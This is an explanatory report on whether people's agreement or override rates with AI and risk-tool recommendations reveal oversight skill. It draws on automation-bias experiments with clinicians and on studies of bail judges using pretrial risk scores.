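Even if high agreement is suspicious, rewarding people for disagreeing fails for the same reason as rewarding agreement, since the override rate is one minus the agreement rate. An overseer paid a bonus for each override would earn the most by overriding everything, and with a 90% accurate AI she would be right 10% of the time.

A target range is less crude but has a similar weakness. Someone who picks 10% of claims at random and reverses the AI's verdict on them has a 90% agreement rate, the same as the perfect overseer, but her final accuracy is 82%, lower than the rubber-stamper's. Both she and the perfect overseer are within the 5 to 15% range of overrides that the National Institute of Corrections recommends. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight,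 and recommends that organisations combine such figures with a reading of actual cases.

People may also disagree in order to look clever. *Yes-Men and No-Men* (Kim and Ryu, 2003) describes both temptations. A person may follow an instruction against their own evidence because the instruction contains information. But if only they know how good their evidence is, they may defy the instruction to make others think their evidence is very good. Whether an organisation gets yes-men or no-men probably depends on what it admires. A firm that celebrates reviewers for disagreeing with the algorithm should expect some to disagree even when it is right.

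Paying only for overrides that prove correct doesn't solve the problem either, unless the employer also penalizes incorrect ones. Someone who reverses every verdict catches all of the AI's errors and collects every bonus. The employer has to count both the errors an overseer catches and the correct verdicts she reverses, which it can do only on cases whose answers it knows.

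## Experiments on what people do when the AI is wrong

Researchers can measure catch rates in an experiment because they pick the cases and often decide which ones the AI will get wrong. Psychologists were doing this in flight simulators by the 1990s, and most of the recent work is with doctors. The results vary widely. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists gave the right answer on only a fifth of the cases where the advice was wrong. In another, intensive-care physicians stopped 83% of the dangerous recommendations.

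### Where the idea came from

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the volunteers were 80 students, and the half who flew with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who relied on their instruments alone.

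Skitka's group distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice even though the instruments contradict it, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. A NASA study, *Automation*, compared people with and without an aid on the same events and concluded that at least the omission errors come from having the aid rather than from general complacency. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly.

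An omission error counts as agreement, because neither the AI nor the reviewer raised an alarm. If the software only logs how people respond to alerts, the case doesn't appear in the figures.

### The mammogram experiment

Most later studies use a similar design. Researchers collect cases whose right answers they know, attach a suggestion to each one, make some of the suggestions wrong on purpose, and count how often people answer correctly. (Employers can do something similar with planted cases.) The simplest analysis compares people's accuracy on cases with right suggestions to their accuracy on cases with wrong ones. But the cases with wrong suggestions might happen to be harder, so it is better to compare people with and without suggestions on the same cases.

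Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

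When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). In the release, Dratsch said he had expected wrong advice to influence less experienced radiologists in particular, but was surprised that it also affected the most experienced.

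The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, with a gap of less than three percentage points between inexperienced and very experienced radiologists. A hospital that looked only at those cases would see little difference in skill. On the other 12 mammograms, where the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers' catch rate was more than twice that of the inexperienced readers. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, which could lead to unnecessary follow-up for a healthy woman.

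These figures don't apply directly to a working hospital. The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The very experienced group had only five members. The radiologists also saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done on the 12 difficult ones without advice.

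It isn't obvious whether the high error rate raises or lowers the catch rate. Frequent errors give people a chance to notice that a system is unreliable and start checking it more carefully. If the system made one mistake in 200 cases, a radiologist might go for days without seeing a reason to doubt it, and her catch rate could be even lower than in the experiment. Errors that researchers invent may also be harder or easier to spot than the ones a real system makes.

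### When the AI misses a cancer

Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted the same 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. Because the readers and examinations were the same both ways, harder cases can't explain the fall. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time.

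This is the same omission error seen in the flight simulator, in a much more serious setting. The readers didn't click to accept bad advice, but they relied on the AI to show them where to look, and it marked nothing. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so Sánchez treats it as an early signal rather than an estimate of what happens in screening.

False alarms seem to affect experienced people less. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some scans contained a harmless feature that the AI marked as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

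A 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a smaller effect than Dratsch and colleagues did. The trainees chose the correct BI-RADS category in 72.7% of readings with a correct AI risk estimate and 62.0% with a wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of correct decisions about what to do next fell further, from 84.0% to 67.3%. Here too, early-stage trainees lost accuracy while advanced ones did not. The trainees saw an estimate of cancer risk, whereas Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggested BI-RADS category, which was probably easier to copy.

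Showing how the AI reached its answer helps somewhat. In an experiment with manipulated AI output, heatmaps of the image areas that influenced the system cut biased decisions among junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Even with the heatmaps, the most experienced readers made a biased decision in about one in six manipulated cases.

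### Faulty advice from a language model

A language model can give reasons for a wrong diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether wrong model output would still mislead doctors trained in how these models fail. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically.

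Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with the usual reference sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers for the quality of the diagnosis, the evidence and the proposed next steps.

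The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the faulty group came with good advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the faulty group's accuracy on the other three must have been about 62%. That is still much better than most of the radiologists did. One reason may be that consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group did so. Some physicians may therefore have avoided the errors because they never saw them, not because they caught them.

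Qazi and colleagues showed that trained physicians are still vulnerable to AI errors. But as Sánchez notes, everyone in the trial had been trained, so it can't show whether the training made them less vulnerable.

People also defer to human experts. In an experiment cited by Sánchez, incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which clinicians deferred more if they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. This is a reason to ask for a blind judgement first, even when it isn't needed to measure people.

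### Mistakes that nobody planted

Invented errors are convenient, but they can't show whether real AI systems and people fail on the same cases, which matters a lot for oversight. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used the actual output of an AI system that had done well in the laboratory but badly on hospital images. The system was right on 12 of the 21 X-ray examinations in the study, and on one of the others it gave a wrong answer with 99.3% confidence.

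The participants were 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Each judged whether the images in three randomly assigned examinations showed any pathology, such as a fracture. They judged first without help, then after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally after seeing its yes/no diagnosis with a percentage confidence. Between the first and last judgement, average accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points on examinations the AI got right and fell by 4.8 points on those it got wrong.

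Before seeing the AI's answers, participants were right on 49.2% of the examinations the AI got right and 62.3% of those it got wrong. People therefore did better where the AI failed, which is close to ideal for pairing the two. They lost some of that advantage after seeing the AI's answers, but their overall accuracy still rose. If correct answers kept helping and wrong answers kept hurting as much as they did here, the system's advice would help overall as long as it was right more than about a quarter of the time (4.8 divided by 18.2).

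Students said the AI's diagnosis had changed their mind in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. But the students gained less when the AI was right (13.0 points, compared with 14.7 for the radiographers) and lost more when it was wrong (9.6 points, compared with 4.3). The radiographers were apparently better at judging when to change their minds. However, the conditions were far from clinical, as 40 of the 94 participants took part on a mobile phone and only three used a diagnostic workstation.

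Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found something closer to the opposite pattern. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases the researchers had chosen to be difficult. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses. The doctor could see the suggestions in 140 consultations, and in the other 120 they were hidden. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

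The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was correct in 75% of consultations when the assistant's suggestions were visible and 65% when they were hidden. The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and their first diagnosis matched the error in 29 of them (57%). Deference alone does not explain these matches, because doctors also made the same mistake as the assistant in 19 of the 47 consultations (40%) where its leading suggestion was wrong but hidden.

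The difference between 57% and 40% could be due to chance. If the estimates are about right, most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have happened anyway, because the same patients misled both the doctor and the AI. Counting all 29 accepted errors in a case log as deference would therefore overstate how common it was.

Doctors may also have caught a smaller share of the AI's wrong suggestions when they could see them, on a less comforting reading of the same counts. This reading assumes that a doctor's first diagnosis was right whenever it matched a correct suggestion. Doctors must then have reached the other correct first diagnoses without the AI's help. There were 14 of these in the 120 consultations with hidden suggestions and six in the 140 with visible ones. On this assumption, the catch rate was at most about 30% when doctors couldn't see the AI's wrong suggestion and 12%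 when they could. These rates are approximate because the numbers are small and the assistant sometimes offered several likely diagnoses.

### When people do catch the errors

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise the prescription. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's recommended doses automatically.

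Each physician saw six recommendations written by the researchers, two of which were unsafe because they called for extreme overdoses or underdoses. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure was 92% when it included cases where the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have stopped the recommendation too. Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Junior physicians were slightly less likely than senior ones to stop an unsafe recommendation, though the difference could be due to chance. They were much more likely to ask for a second opinion (70% versus 28%).

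This is a far better result than in the mammogram experiment, and several features of the design probably contributed. The physicians had committed to a dose before they saw the AI's. They had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them easier to stop. A direct question about stopping the AI, unlike an accept button, may also have prompted some physicians to consider doing so.

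Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians showed that they looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, but didn't go back to the patient's chart or monitor to find out why. They seem to have recognised a bad dose from what they already knew. If so, the result may not extend to subtler errors, which a physician would have to look up.

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The fault caused the tool to display some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even when going against the tool required a supervisor's approval.

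Nobody had told these screeners to expect a test, and their decisions affected real families. They also had information that the score didn't fully capture, including what the caller had told them. Even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction, so De-Arteaga and her co-authors could tell that the tool had miscalculated, but not whether a particular child was safe or in danger. Still, the screeners agreed with the tool less often when it malfunctioned, as skilled overseers should.

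### When people should have listened

Experiments with planted errors measure only one kind of mistake, accepting bad advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) looked at whether physicians would take good advice. Fifty American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by a white man for half of them and a Black woman for the other half. They answered four multiple-choice questions, and after each one they could revise their answer with the help of GPT-4.

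Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second. Much of the gain came from the question about what to do with the patient immediately. Only 12% of physicians initially chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department. A physician who refused to change their answer to that question would have kept an independent opinion, but it would most likely have been wrong.

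The study covered a single case. Every physician received the AI's help, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second chance to think. GPT-4 also worked from a written description that identified an abnormality on the heart trace, while the physicians had to spot it for themselves. Goh and colleagues think this difference is unlikely to explain the result, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality.

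However, physicians don't always take good advice. Sánchez describes another randomised trial led by Goh, in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In that trial, physicians would very probably have been more accurate if they had agreed with the model more often.

One recent clinical trial bears on the laboratory results, though the medical section below covers most evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely distinguish them. If doctors had been copying all of the chatbot's assessments, the two sets of notes should have looked different. The test would probably miss a doctor who deferred only occasionally.

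### Agreement beside accuracy

Four of the experiments have enough published figures to calculate at least a rough agreement rate for each group. For Rainey and colleagues, the calculation weights the final accuracy figures by the number of examinations the AI got right (12) and wrong (nine). For Cusacovich and colleagues, agreement means that the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's leading suggestion, and accuracy means that the first diagnosis was right. For Festor and colleagues, agreement means letting a recommendation go ahead, and accuracy means stopping unsafe recommendations and allowing safe ones.

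| Experiment and group | AI right | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainey and colleagues, students | 57% | 54% | 54% |
| Rainey and colleagues, qualified radiographers | 57% | 53% | 65% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, AI hidden | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, AI visible | 64% | 73% | 56% |
| Festor and colleagues, all physicians | 67% | 53% | 75% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 70% | 56–80% | 62% |
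| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | 70% | 57–79% | 64% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 70% | 58–74% | 71% |

Dratsch and colleagues' rows give a range because BI-RADS has more than two categories, so a radiologist who rejects a wrong suggestion may still choose another wrong answer. The top of each range applies if every mistake on the 12 mammograms where the AI was wrong copied the AI's answer. In that case, the less accurate groups agreed with the AI more often. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than they would have by accepting every suggestion, and the difference was slight.

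The clearest comparison is between the students and the qualified radiographers, whose agreement rates were within two percentage points of each other. An employer ranking the two groups by agreement would have put the students very slightly ahead, but the radiographers were 11 points more accurate. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so the true gap may be smaller. In the primary-care simulation, agreement was 18 points higher when doctors could see the suggestions, but their first diagnoses were only about six points more accurate. The physicians in intensive care had one of the lowest agreement rates in the table and the highest accuracy, but their task was too different from the others for the comparison to mean much.

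An employer, however, would be scoring individuals, and group averages can't show whether the people who agree with the AI most are also the most accurate. None of these experiments reports each participant's agreement rate alongside that person's accuracy, and most gave each person too few cases for that to be useful. The physicians in Festor's study each saw two unsafe recommendations, so an individual's catch rate could only be 0, 50 or 100%. Rainey's participants each saw three examinations in total.

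Festor and colleagues came closest to testing individuals. They checked whether physicians whose initial doses were far from their colleagues' average were more likely to accept unsafe advice. The physicians who accepted the most unsafe recommendations tended to be further from the average, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

Cusacovich and colleagues grouped their doctors by how well they did without the AI. Seeing its suggestions raised accuracy by about 35 points in the weakest quarter and made no clear difference in the strongest. Following the AI may therefore help some doctors in a clinic but not others. Because the study had only 13 doctors, the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test. They have made the data from all 260 consultations public, so anyone could calculate each doctor's agreement and accuracy rates, but each doctor saw the AI's suggestions in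 only seven to 15 consultations.

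## Bail judges and pretrial risk tools

Bail courts provide far more decisions per person than the laboratory experiments did. In one American city, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases with the same risk tool, an average of about 610 each. Economists found no statistically significant relationship between how often a judge overrode the tool and how well that judge predicted defendants' behaviour. They also found that about nine in ten of the judges did worse than the tool alone would have.

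### The decision and the score

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides what happens to the defendant until the case ends. The judge can release the defendant on recognisance (a promise to return to court), release them with added conditions such as regular check-ins, set money bail, or order detention. People who can't pay their bail stay in jail, so high bail often has the same effect as a detention order.

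*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's pretrial services agency gave judges a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of arrest for a new crime. Each score adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. The tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases, including every case with a 6 on the new-crime score. In the rest it recommended release, often with check-ins by phone or in person.

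The report also listed facts that the scores leave out, including the details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and any concerns the pretrial officer had noted. Judges generally decided from this report, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again (either counts as misconduct in the study). Researchers can therefore judge the decisions by a single standard.

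The judges agreed with the tool in 82% of cases. They went against 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

### Errors that nobody sees

Court records show when a released defendant fails to appear, but not whether a detained defendant would have come back. A judge who detained everyone would therefore appear to make no mistakes. Researchers call this problem selective labels because outcomes are seen only for some cases, and the decision itself determines which ones. Here, only released defendants can miss court.

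The city's cases divide as follows.

| Tool recommends | Defendant is | Cases | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released | 28,208 | 14% |
| Release | Detained | 3,784 | Never seen |
| Detain | Released | 3,142 | 29% |
| Detain | Detained | 2,721 | Never seen |

More than half of the overrides (3,784 of 6,926) kept people in jail, so nobody can check how those defendants would have behaved if released. Among defendants released against the tool's advice, 71% had no recorded misconduct, but that doesn't show the judges chose well. Even high-risk defendants mostly appear in court and stay out of trouble, so a judge who released all of them without reading a file might do about as well. A better test is whether a judge identifies lower-risk people more accurately than the tool does.

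It can be misleading to fill the gaps by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, judges also respond to things that the data don't record, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, so the people they detain may differ from the people they release. In the mid-Atlantic city, the choice of assumption could decide the result. None of the judges did worse than the tool if every detained defendant would have committed misconduct, but 98% did worse if none of those defendants would have.

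### Comparing judge and tool at the same release rate

Judges also differ in how many people they are willing to release. A strict judge who releases only the safest defendants should see less misconduct than a lenient one, even if both are equally good at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate:

difference = (misconduct rate among the people the judge released) − (misconduct rate if the tool had released the same share, starting with the lowest scores)

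A positive difference means the judge did worse than the tool. For example, the estimated misconduct rate for the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores is 13%. If a judge releases 80% of her defendants and 16% of those miss court or are rearrested, her difference is three percentage points. A judge who ranks defendants as the tool does, and overrides it only to release more or fewer people, has a difference of zero.

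The 13% is hard to estimate because judges detained some of the people the tool would have released. The solution relies on how the court assigns cases. Judges work rotating shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, which judge each person sees is close to random. Each judge's defendants are therefore about equally risky on average.

The researchers took all defendants with scores at or below a certain cutoff. For each judge, they plotted the share of these defendants released against the misconduct rate of those released. Some judges released nearly everyone in the group, so few of their defendants' outcomes were missing. The researchers fitted a line through the judges' points and extended it to 100% release to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released. They repeated this at nine cutoffs. The estimates rose from 11.5% for the 69% of defendants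 with the lowest scores to 14.7% for all defendants.

Finally, they allowed for luck, since a few hundred cases can make an ordinary judge look very good or very bad. In the raw figures, 76% of judges did worse than the tool, and the adjustment raised the estimate to 90%.

### Most judges did worse than the tool

On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points compared with the tool at the same release rates, or about 15% of the average rate. According to the study, automating the decisions at the judges' existing release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. The 10% of judges who did better than the tool also tended to have smaller racial disparities in their release decisions.

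The judges performed so poorly on average that releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to 14.7%. The number of incidents would still have risen, from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% figures in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

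When the researchers changed the method, the definition of misconduct or the group of defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the tool stayed between 74% and 98%. The share who did worse than random varied much more, from 14% to 92%. It is therefore reasonable to believe that most of these judges would have done better by following the tool, but much less certain that most would have done better by deciding at random.

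Other research also finds that judges are inconsistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges tended to give the current charge too much weight, for example by releasing high-risk people arrested for minor offenses. A model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it dropped some of their inconsistency.

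The mid-Atlantic results strongly support agreement. A judge who automatically accepted every recommendation would have a difference of zero, better than about nine in ten of her colleagues.

### The override rate and the judge's skill

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group and found that a judge's override rate did not predict, to a statistically significant degree, which group the judge belonged to. Neither did years of experience, a law degree or party affiliation. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, so one such result could be due to chance.

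The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the tool at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. To find out where the groups differed, the researchers trained a model to imitate each one using only the facts available to the tool. The two models performed almost identically, both a little worse than the tool. But defendants' misconduct rate was 1.7 points lower under the high-skill judges than under the model imitating them, and 2.8 points higher under the low-skill judges than under theirs. Some gap between the groups was inevitable, since the researchers had sorted the judges by results, but almost none of it came from how the judges used the facts available to the tool. Most of it probably came from how they used other information.

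High-skill and low-skill judges differed in ways that an override rate does not measure. Other things being equal, low-skill judges were about nine points less likely to release a defendant with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct, while high-skill judges were about three points less likely. Low-skill judges also became stricter with unrelated defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Their release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.6 points over the next few shifts. High-skill judges showed no such change, though the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money when deciding whether to set bail, and the low-skill ones gave more weight to race.

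### How much weight the finding can bear

The lack of a significant relationship doesn't prove that agreement and skill are unrelated. When the researchers used each judge's estimated performance instead of the two groups, each extra percentage point in the override rate was associated with 0.2 points more misconduct relative to the tool. The standard error was 0.12, so the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to one about twice that strong. If the estimate is right, a judge who overrides ten points more often than a colleague has a misconduct rate about two points higher, a large difference in a court where the average judge is 2.4 points worse than the tool. Hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendation ended up with worse hires, so the link may be clearer in other jobs.

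Even so, the override rate explained only about 6% of the variation in the judges' estimated performance. Errors in those estimates lower the figure, but a manager would face the same errors.

The high-skill label is also loose. A judge counted as high-skill unless the estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was at least 90%, so a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse would qualify. Nineteen judges qualified. If only about 10% of the 62 judges, or about six, truly beat the tool, then most of the 19 probably did not. Grouping judges this way could easily hide a real difference in override rates between those six and everyone else. Angelova and her co-authors warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to grade individual judges reliably, even with several hundred cases for most of them.

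Judges' skill does appear to be real and lasting, though. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. The researchers could therefore learn something about who was good at the job from outcomes corrected for selective labels, but little or nothing from the override rate.

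A court administrator could conclude from the study that most judges should follow the tool more often to reduce average misconduct at current release rates. The administrator could also conclude that agreement is a poor guide to which judges can be left to decide without review. The judges with the highest agreement may be somewhat better than average as a group, but mainly because they make fewer bad overrides. The data provide no evidence that a high agreement threshold would pick out the judges who beat the tool.

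### A trial in which the tool did worse than the judge

Whether judges should follow a risk tool depends on which tool it is. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is release without a deposit. Chance determined whether the judge saw the results and recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a prominent risk tool based on criminal history and age.

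Randomisation offers another way around selective labels. Suppose researchers randomly split 200 defendants into two groups of 100, and the judge uses the tool for only one group. Each group should have about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. In this example the number is 75, though nobody knows it. If, without the tool, the judge gives signature bonds to 55 people who then stay out of trouble, and with the tool to 57, needless cash bail falls from 20 cases to 18. The fall would be two whatever the hidden number was, so the researchers can measure the change in needless bail without knowing its original level.

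The judge agreed with the tool in 69.9% of cases when its recommendation was hidden and 75.5% when it was visible. The recommendations clearly had some influence, but they didn't significantly change the share of wrong decisions, whether the outcome measured was missing court, a new crime or a new violent crime.

These figures also show that the tool may account for little of an agreement rate. The judge matched the tool's recommendation 75.5% of the time after seeing it and 70% of the time without seeing it. Someone who saw only the first figure might overestimate how much the judge relied on the tool. Doctors in the primary-care simulation also often matched suggestions they couldn't see.

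On its own, the tool would have been harsher than the judge. In the cases where the judge didn't see its advice, the tool recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge imposed it 25% of the time. The researchers couldn't observe what would have happened under the tool alone, so they calculated the best and worst outcomes consistent with the data. Even in the best case, the tool would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts.

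This doesn't necessarily contradict the mid-Atlantic study. Angelova and colleagues tested how well the tool ranks defendants, so they held the release rate constant. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the actual recommendations, including the threshold for how much risk is too much. A tool can rank people quite well and still give bad advice if its threshold is too low. Whether the judge or the tool did better also depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a missed risk. For new violent crime, the judge does better if a needless cash bail is at least about a third as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit such a crime.

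The trial results are provisional because they cover only about 40% of the enrolled cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. But they show why an agency would need to test its own tool before treating agreement with it as good judgement.

### Agreement with the tool or just leniency

The most favourable evidence for agreement comes from *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND. The report examined how often judges released people when a tool recommended it. About 15% of judges did so less than 40% of the time, and 22% did so more than 70% of the time. The area a judge represented and the judge's age and previous occupation helped to predict this rate, but the researchers could not explain half of the variation with anything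 they knew about the judges.

Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did, but reoffending did not differ between the two groups. The comparison covers everyone assigned to a judge, since counting only released defendants could have made strict judges look better. If strict judges had been detaining the people most likely to reoffend, their defendants as a whole should have reoffended less. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more often. RAND concludes that judges who rarely follow the tool could follow it more often without harming public safety.

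Those judges would probably have made better decisions if they had agreed with the tool more often. But RAND measured agreement only with recommendations to release. A judge who released everyone without reading any case files would score 100%, so the measure can't distinguish judges who trust the tool from judges who are lenient anyway.

The same difficulty arises with judges in New York City. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023, using a measure much like the concurrence rate that pretrial agencies report. The city's tool predicts whether people will attend court, and it recommended release on recognisance for 88% of them. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felonies and 30% of violent felonies. When the tool advised against release on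 recognisance, agreement instead rose with the seriousness of the charge, from 75% in misdemeanours to 89% in nonviolent felonies and 96% in violent felonies.

In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges followed recommendations to release 72% of the time, the highest rate of the five boroughs. They followed recommendations against release only 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 97% in the other boroughs. An agency that scored judges by agreement would rank the Bronx first or last depending on which rate it used. The simplest explanation for both rates is that Bronx judges release more people in these cases whatever the tool recommends.

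Goh, Rempel and Weill caution that their data can't show whether judges looked at the recommendations. The matches might be coincidental, with judges weighing similar facts and often reaching the same conclusion as the tool. The researchers still regard the low rates for felonies as a problem and call for training, partly because 90% of the people whom the tool recommended for release, and who were released, attended every court date. Selective labels weaken this argument, because the figure leaves out the people who stayed in jail, who may have been less likely to attend.

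Their other argument is stronger. Judges were less likely to follow a release recommendation if the person had earlier warrants, convictions or unstable housing, although the tool had already counted all of these against the person. RAND also found that judges often departed from a tool because they weighed criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily against defendants than the tool did. In New York's violent felony cases, judges followed release recommendations for 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants. About half of that gap remained after the researchers accounted for other differences between cases. Judges' disagreement with a tool can therefore do harm, and it may harm some groups more than others.

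### Reasons to follow a recommendation besides accuracy

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on these tools, although they note that good studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States. In Virginia, the influence of an advisory risk tool on judges' sentencing fell over time. When judges do follow a tool, they may have reasons other than believing it is right.

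In a natural experiment in Kentucky, bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Albright found, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, that a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more likely in marginal cases. If judges would otherwise have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases, the recommendation would raise that number to between 65 and 70. Albright separates this effect from that of the prediction itself, and finds the results consistent with recommendations changing the downsides of certain decisions.

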